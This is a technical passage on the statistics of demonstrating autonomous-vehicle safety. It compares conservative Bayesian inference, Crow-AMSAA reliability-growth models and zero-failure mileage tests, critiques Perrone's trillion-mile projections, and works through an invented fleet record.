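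A 50% belief in the strictest target requires almost the same distance as the zero-failure test, but here the 95% is the probability that this vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. That probability is only as reliable as the prior belief. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time. Passing the test raises the odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

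### Claims close to the target or beyond it

The required mileage grows as the claim p approaches the target ε, because the denominator p − ε shrinks. With a 90% prior belief that a vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, showing that it is at least 50 times safer takes 6.9 billion miles. Showing that it is at least 90 times safer takes 62 billion miles, which is more than the 25 billion miles required by a zero-failure test for the same claim.

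No number of test miles can support a claim that the fatality rate is lower than the target, ε. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at or below ε, which is consistent with a prior that gives no probability to rates below ε. Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero however many miles are driven. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the method cannot support a stronger conclusion than the assessor's evidence allows. An assessor with separate grounds for believing the rate is lower can add that belief, and the method will then support stricter claims.

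### After a death

One death changes the worst prior. The good share θ no longer sits at ε but at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because a death is least likely there and so does most damage to the belief that the vehicle is good. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, to allow for events such as a burst tyre that no software can prevent. If f is the floor and k the number of deaths, each death adds ln(p/f) to the top of the formula, and f replaces ε at the bottom:

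n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + k × ln(p/f)] / (p − f)

(This version applies when the observed rate k/n is above ε but no higher than p, as in all the examples here.)

Their table of results compares different claims. Its classical entry for 43 deaths, 4.97 billion miles, is RAND's distance for showing that an AV's fatality rate is below the human 1.09 per 100 million miles. The Bayesian entries beside it are distances for showing a rate below 0.872, which is 20% stricter. The entries for one death have the same problem, with a Bayesian bound of 0.412. Exact calculations for the human rate give a fairer comparison:

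| Method, 95% confidence | 43 deaths, as published | 43 deaths, human rate | 1 death, as published | 1 death, human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion | 5.09 billion | 243 million | 435 million |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 6.40 billion | 5.09 billion | 1.15 billion | 435 million |
| CBI, 90% prior belief | 78.9 billion | 64.0 billion | 3.88 billion | 1.56 billion |

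The published classical figures already test against the human fatality rate, but they rely on RAND's normal approximation. Exact Poisson bounds increase the required distance by about 2% when there are 43 deaths and by 79% when there is one. Treating all fatality rates as equally likely before the test gives the same distances as the exact classical method, so the apparent disagreement between the two disappears. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) still requires far more driving than either.

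Much of that extra driving results from the floor. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile would mean one death in about 300 years of all US driving, which is far too low given tyre and engine failures, let alone crashes that other drivers cause. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² cuts the distance needed if one death occurs from 1.56 billion to about 920 million miles. Raising it to the target rate cuts the distance to 496 million miles, close to the classical 435 million. The calculation with the lowest floor is cautious, but it allows for the possibility that the assessor was 90% sure the car was practically perfect.

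Zhao and colleagues also consider a company that records a death, finds no design fault and attributes the death to bad luck. If the company had just completed its 69 million miles, it would need about 1.49 billion more to support the same claim again. A death adds more miles under CBI than in the classical test because it contradicts the belief that made the short test possible.

### New versions and new cities

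The model so far describes one unchanging vehicle. Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended it to two versions, so that a developer could reuse miles from version A when assessing version B. The assessor again has a belief θ that A meets the target, and adds a probability φ (phi) that B's fatality rate is no higher than A's. The same calculation applies when a vehicle moves from one city to another.

With θ at 90% and φ at 99%, the worst prior gives an 89% chance that both versions are at the target, a 10% chance that both are slightly worse than human drivers, and a 1% chance that A is nearly perfect but the update has made B worse than human drivers. Fatality-free miles on version A make the second possibility less likely, but they are not evidence against the third.

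Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs 19 million. At 80% confidence, Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million, although their formula gives 177 million. That is more than twice the distance A needed, even though the assessor now has more evidence, because the assessor has a direct 90% belief that A meets the target but only the comparison with A to support B. At 95% confidence, B needs 73 million miles, slightly more than if the assessor ignored A and started with a 90% belief that B meets the target.

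More driving by the old version, A, reduces the miles B needs only up to a point. At 80%, B always needs at least 161 million miles, however far A has driven. At 99%, B needs no miles once A has driven about 93 million, but it needs them again if A drives more than about 14 billion. A's record is then so good that, under the worst prior, it implies A is nearly perfect, which makes B more likely to be the worse of the two. This reasoning is correct under the worst prior, but it gives a reason to doubt that any assessor holds that prior.

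Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation and a growing library of repeat tests could justify a high φ. Littlewood and Strigini are less hopeful, citing evidence that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Small doubts about each update also accumulate. If each weekly update has an independent 1% chance of making the car worse, the chance that none of a year's updates does so is 59%. With φ at 59%, B would need about 266 million miles, so A's record would barely reduce the mileage required.

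Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, deal with the paradox by including a separate belief that the AV meets its target in the new setting. Their example is an unchanged AV that has driven through winter and will now drive in summer, when dangerous conditions are less common. They count traffic scenarios instead of miles, and want to show that the AV fails in fewer than one in 1,000. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the AV meets a target of one failure in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% sure that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

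After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they report 84.4% confidence with no winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds little. The confidence figures seem too high, because a prior with 80% of its weight at the target and 20% just above the limit is compatible with all the stated beliefs but gives 82.7% instead of 84.4%. The estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace 120 summer ones is therefore also doubtful, and it may overstate the value of the winter evidence.

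### Predicting the next miles

An operator may care more about the chance of a death in the next year's driving than about the fatality rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found the prior that makes this kind of prediction most pessimistic, including in cases with past failures. With the 90% prior belief about the AV and 69 million fatality-free miles, their result gives at least a 95.6% chance of another 100 million miles without a death. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 41% for the same driving record because it assumes an observer with almost no prior knowledge.

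The worst prior for this prediction puts the doubtful 10% at 0.94 deaths per 100 million miles, whereas the worst prior for a claim about the rate puts it just above the human rate of 1.09. The lower rate is worse here because a slightly safer vehicle is more likely to have finished the test without a death and can still kill someone afterwards. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives optimistic results. For example, after 500 million miles without a death, the prior behind the mileage formula gives an expected fatality rate of 0.011 per 100 million miles, while the true worst case is 0.019.

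CBI also assumes that failures are independent. It protects an assessor from choosing an overly optimistic prior, but it is conservative only if this model of how failures occur is correct. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions substantially.

### What could justify a 90% belief

The 69-million-mile result holds only if someone has good reason, before road testing, to be 90% sure that the AV is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues argue that an assessor needs high confidence before allowing any public tests. But a developer can begin testing with a human safety driver in the car, which requires much less confidence in the software.

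A developer's past successes are one possible basis for confidence in a new vehicle before its road test. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% chance therefore requires eight successes with no failures. Here a success means an AV that is 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing this for one vehicle takes 27.5 billion miles of driving without a failure. The developer would have to complete eight such tests to justify cutting the ninth vehicle's much shorter test by three quarters. This estimate is generous because the formula assumes that the new vehicle is similar to the earlier ones.

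Zhao and colleagues see more promise in a simple safety monitor that stops the car when the main software makes a dangerous mistake, because engineers can check the monitor by conventional methods if it does not use machine learning. If the main software makes a potentially fatal error once every million miles and the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 10,000, multiplying the two rates gives one death in 10 billion miles, which is roughly the target of being 100 times safer than human drivers.

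The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main software fails. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish this independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely because some situations are hard for any system, so a failure in one component makes a failure in the other more likely. If the monitor misses one in 100 of the main software's errors, the combined rate is one death in 100 million miles, about the same as for human drivers.

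AV monitors are also hard to make independent of the software they check. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the tracked positions of nearby objects to decide whether to intervene. If a machine-learned system produces those tracks and misses a pedestrian, the monitor will probably miss the pedestrian too.

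The same paper examines how far road records can justify confidence in a monitor. A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by stopping the car for no reason, and a log may record a failure without showing which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to interpret such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. More detailed logs help, but someone still has to judge what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened, and their model assumes that those judgements are correct.

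Simulation is another possible source of prior confidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that simulation can support safety claims only with a statistical account of how simulated results relate to real ones. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues described justifying strong enough prior beliefs as "an unsolved problem". The later extensions of CBI do not solve it, since they all take the beliefs as given.

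An error in the prior belief leads to an error in the result. If the evidence justified a prior belief of only 50% instead of 90%, a clean record of 69 million miles would give 68% confidence that the AV is at least as safe as human drivers, not 95%. The target of 100 times safer is also unrealistic if the count includes deaths that other drivers cause. A 90% belief that the AV is twice as safe as human drivers would be much easier to defend. It would require 137 million miles without a death, about half as many as the zero-failure test, but with that prior, no amount of further driving would show that the AV was more than twice as safe.

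## Reliability-growth models and the mileages they project

The calculations so far either hold the fatality rate constant or treat each new software version as another vehicle to test. Reliability-growth models instead assume that the failure rate falls along a smooth curve as developers find and fix faults. An analyst can fit this curve to the combined mileage of all versions and extend it to estimate when the vehicle will be safe enough.

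### From Duane's plots to Crow's model

J. T. Duane of General Electric studied failures in aircraft generators, hydro-mechanical devices and a jet engine that were still in development. Duane divided cumulative failures by cumulative test time, plotted this failure rate against cumulative test time on logarithmic axes, and found that the points lay close to a straight line. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) reported that quite different machines improved at remarkably similar rates, and proposed using the line to plan development and predict progress.

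In 1974 Larry Crow replaced the line drawn through data points with a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. Unlike the line, this model accounts for chance, so it can be used to calculate confidence intervals and run statistical tests. The US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised the model, now called Crow-AMSAA. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), American defence programmes routinely treat it as the industry standard.

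The model describes a loop in which engineers test a system until it fails, look for the cause, change the design and test again to see whether the change worked. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) distinguishes a fix, which changes the design, from a repair, which replaces a broken part with an identical one and leaves the failure rate unchanged. Replacing a cracked camera on an AV is a repair, while retraining the software that misread the camera's images is a fix. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also count retraining and policy changes as fixes.

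Progress slows because common faults tend to appear first. Fixing them greatly reduces the failure rate. The rarer faults that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one reduces the rate less.

### The Crow-AMSAA model

If t is the cumulative distance driven, the expected number of failures up to t is

E(t) = K × t^(1−g)

K sets the scale, and g is the growth exponent. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

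r(t) = (1 − g) × K × t^(−g)

At g = 0 the rate is constant and the model is the ordinary Poisson process. The system is improving if g is positive and getting worse if g is negative. The average rate so far is K × t^(−g), so the current rate is always 1 − g times the average. At g = 0.5, a fleet's latest version is twice as reliable as the fleet has been on average.

Duane wrote the growth exponent g as α. Crow used β for the exponent of the cumulative count, which equals 1 − g, so a lower β means faster growth.

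To estimate g, an analyst needs the total distance T and the distances x₁, x₂, …, x_N at which the N failures occurred. The maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the values that make the observed record most probable, are

g = 1 − N / [ln(T/x₁) + ln(T/x₂) + … + ln(T/x_N)]

K = N / T^(1−g)

An early failure has a large T/x and so raises the estimate of g. The estimated current rate is (1 − g) × N/T.

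The Department of Defense gives an example with 27 failures in 900 hours, the first after 7.8 hours and the last after 858.3. The logarithms add up to 37.7, so g is 0.28. The failure rate averaged one every 33 hours over the whole test, but by the end it was one every 47 hours.

Before relying on such a curve, an analyst should check that the failures really are becoming rarer. The Laplace trend test compares their average time with the midpoint of the test:

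L = (average of the x's − T/2) / (T / √(12N))

If the failure rate were constant, failures would be spread evenly and L would be near zero. In the example, the average failure time is 334 hours and the midpoint is 450, which gives L = −2.3. A system that was not improving would produce a value this low only about 1% of the time.

So the improvement is probably real, but its speed is uncertain. A 90% confidence interval for g runs from about 0.04 to 0.49. A tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about 105 times the test time so far if g is at the upper end of that interval, and about 10²³ times if it is at the lower end. *A General Framework for Learning Curve Reliability Growth Models* similarly reports that maximum-likelihood estimates were unstable in numerical trials of short tests with few systems.

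### The mileage at which the curve reaches a target

Suppose a fleet has driven t₀ miles and needs to cut its current failure rate by a factor F. Under the model, the rate at a later mileage T, divided by the rate at t₀, is (T/t₀)^(−g). Setting this equal to 1/F gives

T = t₀ × F^(1/g)

K cancels, so the required mileage depends only on the miles driven so far, the improvement needed and the growth exponent. The table shows the required mileage as a multiple of the miles driven so far.

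| Cut in failure rate | g = 0.5 | g = 0.34 | g = 0.3 | g = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 20 |
| Tenfold | 100 | 870 | 2,150 | 22,000 |
| Hundredfold | 10,000 | 760,000 | 4.6 million | 500 million |

If a fleet's fatality rate falls in proportion to its cumulative miles raised to the power −g, a fleet with 100 million miles and twice the human fatality rate would reach the human rate at 400 million miles with g = 0.5, or at about 1 billion with g = 0.3.

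Duane thought a g of 0.5 could serve for all systems, which the Department of Defense calls unrealistic. In its historical data on systems tested by time or distance, g ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.34. At that mean, a tenfold improvement takes nearly nine times as many miles as at 0.5. The range is only a rough guide for AVs because the data came from military systems and software may be quicker to fix than hardware.

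Most defence programmes have also needed much smaller improvements than an early AV would. The time between failures at the start of past programmes was 15% to 47% of the final goal, so they needed a two- to sevenfold improvement. A curve that fits improvements of that size well may still be badly wrong when used to project a thousandfold improvement.

One reason for doubt is that the curve has no lower limit, while fixes can usually reduce the failure rate only so far. If developers fix faults that account for a share m of the initial failure rate, and each fix removes a share d of its fault's rate, the failure rate cannot fall below (1 − m × d) times its starting value. The Department of Defense reports an average d of 0.70 and advises against planning on an m above 0.96 for the newly developed part of a system. These values limit the improvement to about threefold, while a tenfold improvement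 requires m × d to be at least 0.90. Software fixes may remove more of a fault's rate, and an AV developer can also replace the sensors and software, but a new design may justify starting a new curve instead of extending the old one.

The choice of curve matters too. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) lists several alternatives from software engineering. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the cumulative number of failures grows logarithmically, and the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The Goel-Okumoto model, a special case of the paper's Weibull curve, assumes a finite total number of failures and a failure rate that falls exponentially. The Gompertz curve also has a finite total, but its failure rate can rise before it falls.

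These models can agree about the present and still disagree about the future. Suppose three of them give the same current failure rate and the same current speed of improvement, equivalent to g = 0.5. The mileages at which they predict further improvement are then very different:

| Model | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Crow-AMSAA | 100 times present miles | 10,000 times |
| Musa-Okumoto | 19 times | 199 times |
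| Goel-Okumoto | 5.6 times | 10.2 times |

The Goel-Okumoto assumption seems too optimistic for driving, because roads, vehicles and human behaviour keep changing and can produce new kinds of failure. But data from a short test often cannot show which curve is right.

### Perrone's trillions of miles

The largest mileage estimates for AVs come from this kind of extrapolation. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) combines the Crow-AMSAA model with forecasts of computing power and regulatory delays. Perrone is the founder and chief executive of the AV company Perrone Robotics, and used AI tools to help find some of the mathematics and format the paper.

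Perrone writes the fatality rate as α × t^(−β) × s, where s is the average number of deaths in a fatal incident. Here β is the growth exponent g itself, not Crow's 1 − g. (A reader who mistook Perrone's 0.3 for Crow's β would think that g was 0.7 and that a tenfold improvement took only 27 times the miles.) With α = 0.01, s = 2 and a target of one death per 100 million miles, the rate has to fall by a factor of 2 million:

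T = (0.01 × 2 / 0.00000001)^(1/g) = 2,000,000^(1/g)

At g = 0.5 this is 4 trillion miles, somewhat more than all Americans drive in a year. At g = 0.3 it is about 10²¹ miles, or 300 million years of US driving.

The result follows from the formula, but the starting rate makes little sense. Since t^(−g) equals 1 when t is 1, α is the failure rate after one mile. These failures are fatal, because the formula multiplies the rate by two deaths per failure. The calculation therefore describes a vehicle that starts with a fatal crash every 100 miles. At g = 0.5, it would kill about 40 people in its first million miles and 80,000 before reaching the target. At g = 0.3, the total would be 14 trillion. Any developer would stop such a test almost immediately.

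Setting the starting rate of 0.01 at one mile is also arbitrary. If that were the rate after 1,000 miles instead, every projected mileage would be 1,000 times larger, and nothing in the paper supports one choice over the other.

Perrone describes α as an initial failure rate that engineers should fit to early test data, and suggests 0.01 for an unproven prototype. That is plausible if a failure means any disengagement, an event that requires a human to take over. Hong and colleagues give disengagement rates per 1,000 miles for four companies that tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019: 0.083 for Waymo, 0.12 for Cruise, 0.23 for Pony AI and 0.59 for Zoox. Perrone's starting rate is 10 per 1,000 miles, but at g = 0.3 it would fall to 0.12 after 2.7 million miles, the distance Waymo drove in that period. The curve is therefore fairly close to the real record of disengagements.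 The mistake is to apply it to deaths, which assumes that every disengagement would otherwise have killed two people.

### A projection from an observed rate

A more realistic projection can start from Waymo's 224 disengagements in 2.71 million miles and assume that some share of them would have led to a death if no safety driver had been present. Nobody knows that share, so the next table lists several possible values and, for each, the total mileage at which the curve would reach the 2025 human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

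| Share of disengagements that would have caused a death | Implied deaths per 100 million miles | Miles at g = 0.5 | Miles at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 15 billion | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 153 million | 2.3 billion |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.7 | 6 million | 11 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | already below | already below |

Depending on the unknown share, the projected mileage ranges from trillions of miles to none. Waymo also tested its cars before December 2017, and counting those miles would increase the projections proportionally. The table is also based on the assumption that dangerous faults become rarer at the same rate as all disengagements. Dangerous faults may disappear faster if developers concentrate on them, but the deadliest may be so rare that testing seldom finds them.

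The calculation does show that projections in the trillions of miles, like Perrone's, result from an extremely high starting fatality rate or slow improvement, not from reliability growth in general. A fleet already close to the human rate needs much less improvement, so its projected mileage is lower.

### Perrone's Poisson test and timelines

Perrone also calculates the mileage needed for a zero-failure test. With a target of 0.71 deaths per 100 million miles, half of an assumed human rate of 1.42, and the distance doubled as a safety margin, the result is 844 million miles at 95% confidence. The derivation contains an error, since it first requires the probability of no deaths to be at least 95% and then replaces ln(C) with ln(1 − C) "for convenience", though the two logarithms differ by a factor of 58. Apart from the doubling, the final formula is still the usual one for a zero-failure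 test.

For the calendar forecasts, Perrone lowers α to 0.0001, on the grounds that the industry has matured, and sets g to 0.4. The growth formula then gives 10 billion miles for consumer cars, 57 billion for robotaxis and 559 billion for highway trucks. Perrone multiplies these distances by a factor for the complexity of the driving conditions (1, 0.9 and 0.4) to get growth phases of 10, 51 and 224 billion miles. At this value of g, lowering α by a factor of 100 shortens the projection by a factor of 100,000, so the forecast depends largely on a loosely justified choice of α.

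Before the complexity adjustment, the three distances differ only because Perrone assumes one death per fatal incident for consumer cars, two for robotaxis and five for trucks. But Perrone states the target as one fatal incident per 100 million miles, so the number of deaths in each incident should not affect it. Without that factor, the growth phases would be 10 billion miles for consumer cars, 9 billion for robotaxis and 4 billion for trucks.

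Perrone forecasts broad adoption of robotaxis in 2081 and of self-driving trucks in 2253. These dates assume a billion real and simulated miles a year and include time for faster computers, the zero-failure test, production and regulatory approval. Perrone forecasts robotaxi service with little or no remote help in 2051. Waymo had been charging passengers since 2022, but Perrone counts that service as a pilot because of its remote oversight and limited service area. Perrone admits that the truck forecast may mean the model is too conservative.

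### Predicting a rate and demonstrating it

The mileage at which a growth curve reaches the human fatality rate differs from the mileage needed to prove that the fleet has reached it. The Department of Defense uses "demonstrated reliability" only for an estimate based on test data for the configuration under test. Extending the curve beyond the data gives an "extrapolated" reliability, which assumes that test conditions and the effort put into fixes stay the same. A "projected" reliability adds engineers' judgements about future changes, including how well fixes will work.

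The difference can add billions of miles. At g = 0.5, the model projects that the fleet with twice the human fatality rate after 100 million miles will reach the human rate at 400 million miles. If the developer then froze the software and began a zero-failure test, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of passing, the same as any vehicle at the human rate.

To have a good chance of passing, the fleet must first become considerably safer than the test requires. *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, therefore recommends a margin between the growth goal and the requirement. The Department of Defense's rule of thumb is that the expected time between failures should be two to three times the required time. For a threefold margin, the fleet must cut its fatality rate to a sixth, which takes 3.6 billion miles. It would then have an 81% chance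 of passing the 832-million-mile test that allows four deaths. The whole programme would take 4.4 billion miles, 11 times the distance at which the curve first reached the human rate. At g = 0.3, the growth phase alone would take 39 billion miles.

Perrone correctly places a zero-failure test after the growth phase but leaves no margin between the two. A consumer car would finish the growth phase with one fatal failure per 100 million miles, then have to drive 844 million miles without one. At that rate, its chance of passing would be about 0.02%.

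Developers do not strictly need to freeze the software, because the Crow-AMSAA model can also give a confidence bound on the current failure rate from the growth data. The Department of Defense accepts that this bound may supplement or even replace a separate test if the conditions are realistic. The saving in mileage depends on the updates having reduced the failure rate along the model's curve. Pan and colleagues are stricter about AI systems and argue that developers must retest whatever a change affects.

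The National Research Council raises similar concerns. Reliability improves in steps when engineers install fixes, not continuously during testing, and it can fall when conditions become harder. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix its faults and then test it in the heat, the failure rate may rise even though the design is better. An AV fleet's failure rate could rise in the same way when the fleet moves from quiet suburbs to a dense city centre, and anyone relying on a curve based on miles alone would mistake the effect of harder roads for worse software.

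The Council's panel still considers growth models reasonable for planning a test and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them to predict when a system will reach a target without thorough validation for that purpose, and it expects such validation would usually show that they cannot predict reliability "past the very near future". Even tracking is difficult for AV deaths, because the model cannot estimate g with no deaths, and with only a few, the confidence interval is too wide to distinguish rapid improvement from none.

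## One driving record analysed by both methods

The constant-rate and growth methods can give quite different answers from the same data. In an invented example, a fleet drives 600 million miles and has fatal events at 20, 60, 130, 260 and 450 million miles. Each event kills one person, so the fleet's event rate can be compared directly with the human fatality rate. All rates here are per 100 million miles.

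### The constant-rate estimate

Five deaths in 600 million miles is a rate of 0.83 per 100 million miles. If 10.51 deaths were expected, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is 10.51/6, or 1.75 per 100 million miles.

This calculation does not depend on when the deaths happened. The bound would still be 1.75 if all five had occurred in the last month.

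### The growth estimate

The Crow-AMSAA model uses the distance at which each death occurred. The logarithms of total distance over distance at each death are

ln(600/20) + ln(600/60) + ln(600/130) + ln(600/260) + ln(600/450)
= 3.40 + 2.30 + 1.53 + 0.84 + 0.29 = 8.36

The growth exponent and the current rate follow:

g = 1 − 5/8.36 = 0.40

current rate = (1 − 0.40) × 0.83 = 0.50

An exponent of 0.40 is within the usual range. According to *Duane plots*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, nearly all reliability improvement tests have exponents between 0.3, for a minimally effective programme, and 0.6, for one close to the best achieved.

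For the upper bound, the analyst can use a table in Wheeler's *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines* (1990). A current rate of 0.50 means one death every 201 million miles. With five failures, the table's lower limit is 0.352 times that distance, or 71 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 1.42 on the rate. The table gives two-sided 90% intervals, so its lower limit is a one-sided 95% bound. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* corrects the estimate for bias by replacing N with N − 1 in the formula for g. This raises g to 0.52 and lowers the current rate to 0.40, but NIST's approximate upper bound is 1.40, almost the same as Wheeler's.

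Neither method shows that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because both bounds are above the human rate, whether that is RAND's figure of 1.09 or the 2025 figure of 1.10. The confidence that the fleet's rate is below 1.10 is about 65% with the constant-rate method and 88% with the growth model.

### Is there a trend at all?

The trend test that NIST recommends for the Crow-AMSAA model doubles the sum of the logarithms and compares the result, 16.7, with a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. A fleet with a constant rate would produce a value at least this high 8% of the time, so the test does not reject a constant rate at the usual 5% level. Using the formula in ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*, the 90% confidence interval for g is −0.10 to 0.76, so the fleet may have been getting slightly worse or improving very quickly.

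Another of NIST's tests, which uses only the order of the gaps between deaths, leads to a different conclusion. The gaps are 20, 40, 70, 130 and 190 million miles. Each is longer than the one before, and if the rate were constant, the chance of that would be 1 in 120, or 0.8%. This record is invented, though, and real deaths would rarely be so well ordered. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the data, because running several and reporting the most favourable one produces false trends more than 5% of the time.

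### Why the lower estimate is less certain

The growth estimate is lower because it describes the fleet at 600 million miles, whereas 0.83 is an average that includes the early, more dangerous versions. But it is also less precise, because the growth model estimates both the level of the failure rate and its slope from the same five deaths. With N deaths, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√N for a constant rate and roughly √(2/N) for the current rate in a growth model. For five deaths, these are 45% and 63%. The growth model would need ten deaths to match the relative precision of a constant-rate estimate based on five.

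The 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 1.75 under the constant-rate method, a fivefold range, and from 0.11 to 1.42 under the growth method, a thirteenfold range.

The growth estimate also depends heavily on the earliest deaths. If the first had occurred at 1 million miles instead of 20 million, g would be 0.56 and the upper bound 1.04, which is below the human rate, so the fleet would have passed. An earlier death helps the fleet because, in the model, a worse start implies faster improvement, but this is an uncomfortable basis for approving a vehicle. By contrast, moving the last death from 450 to 590 million miles raises the estimated current rate only from 0.50 to 0.52.

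Where the record starts matters as much. Suppose the fleet had also driven 100 million miles without a death before the record began. Including those miles lowers the constant-rate bound from 1.75 to 1.50, as expected. In the growth model, however, they make the early versions look safer, so g drops to 0.05 and the upper bound rises to 1.93. A developer could have good reasons to count or exclude miles driven by an older vehicle or with safety drivers, and the conclusion would depend on that choice.

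### When there are no deaths

If the record contains no deaths, the formula for g gives zero divided by zero. The best-fitting curve has K = 0, which means no deaths at any distance, so every value of g fits equally well. The constant-rate method still gives an upper bound on the fatality rate of 3.00 divided by the distance driven. An analyst who assumes that the fleet's fatality rate has not risen can apply the same bound to the current rate, but the growth model does not lower it.

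A single death adds little information about the fatality rate. With N = 1, NIST's corrected formula gives a current rate of zero because N − 1 = 0. Wheeler's table starts at two failures, where the 90% limits on the distance between failures are 0.20 and 38.7 times the estimate, so the upper limit is nearly 200 times the lower.

### Three ways to treat software updates

If the invented fleet drives 200 million miles a year and gets a major release every six months, it drives 100 million miles on each release, and the record covers six releases in three years. An analyst can pool the miles of all versions, restart the count at each release, or fit the growth curve and extrapolate it. The table gives the 95% upper bound from each treatment at the end of each release.

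| Release | Total miles | Deaths in this release | Pool | Restart | Extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 200 million | 1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 300 million | 1 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 400 million | 0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 500 million | 1 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 600 million | 0 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 1.42 |

Restarting the mileage count with each release is the only treatment that makes no assumption about how versions are related, but this fleet could never complete the test that way. The fleet drives only 100 million miles on each release, and a zero-failure test requires 272 million. It would have to be 2.7 times as large or keep each release for 16 months. Restarting also requires records that link every mile and every death to a software version. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the version and driving conditions with each decision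 a safety monitor makes, though they accept that this may not always be feasible.

Pooling gives a valid bound on the average rate of all versions so far. If deaths continue along the fitted curve, the pooled bound should fall below 1.10 at roughly 1.3 billion miles, three and a half years after the record ends. The growth model's bound should fall below 1.10 at about 870 million miles, 16 months after the record ends. Under the growth model, however, the rate itself falls slowly. At g = 0.40, it would not halve from 0.50 to 0.25 until the fleet had driven 3.4 billion miles, 14 years after the record ends.

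Extrapolation has an advantage because it also uses evidence from older versions. The National Academies list this as a benefit of growth models, which can give narrower confidence intervals than the last test alone. But extrapolation assumes that every release, including the newest, lies on the same curve. NIST describes the model as suited to a period when engineers are continually making improvements, and Wheeler uses it for growth within a test phase. A release with new sensors or a new planning system arguably starts another phase.

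As one compromise between pooling and restarting, NIST suggests giving half weight to earlier data that the analyst does not fully trust, although this weight is also arbitrary. In its Bayesian method, the five deaths and 500 million miles of the first five releases would then count as 2.5 deaths in 250 million miles, plus the latest 100 million miles without a death. Compared with full weight, the estimated rate falls from 0.83 to 0.71, but the 95% limit rises slightly, from 1.53 to 1.58, because there is less evidence. The full-weight limit is itself below the Poisson bound of 1.75 because the method starts from a prior that favours low rates.

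It seems better to decide release by release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes change impact analysis, in which engineers assess how an update affects the safety of the system. They could keep counting miles after a release that only corrects the passenger display, and restart the count after one that replaces the pedestrian-detection software. They would need to decide before anyone sees the new release's record, or developers would be tempted to restart the count after every death.

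### When an update makes the fleet worse

Suppose the fleet's true rate at 600 million miles is 0.50, as the growth model estimates, and the seventh release triples it to 1.50. Later releases do not fix the fault. The fleet then averages one death every 67 million miles, or every four months, and has a 22% chance of going the first six months after the release without one.

Zhao and colleagues warn about this case. An update can make the car less safe even when the failure rate is trending down, and a forecast from the trend will not reflect the bad update until the next failure. Until then, the estimated rate keeps falling. If the first death comes after 67 million miles, the growth estimate will have dropped to 0.42 just before it, less than a third of the true rate.

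The next table assumes that deaths occur at exactly the expected intervals and that the analyst recalculates the estimated rate after each one. It shows the point where that rate reaches the human rate of 1.10.

| Treatment | Deaths after the update | Miles after the update | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at the faulty release | 1 | 67 million | 4 months |
| Pool | 6 | 400 million | 2 years |
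| Extrapolate | 8 | 533 million | 2 years 8 months |

Extrapolation is the slowest because it starts from the lowest estimate and because refitting the curve to the new deaths only slows the estimated improvement. After eight new deaths, g is still slightly positive, so the model still shows the fleet improving slightly even though its fatality rate has tripled.

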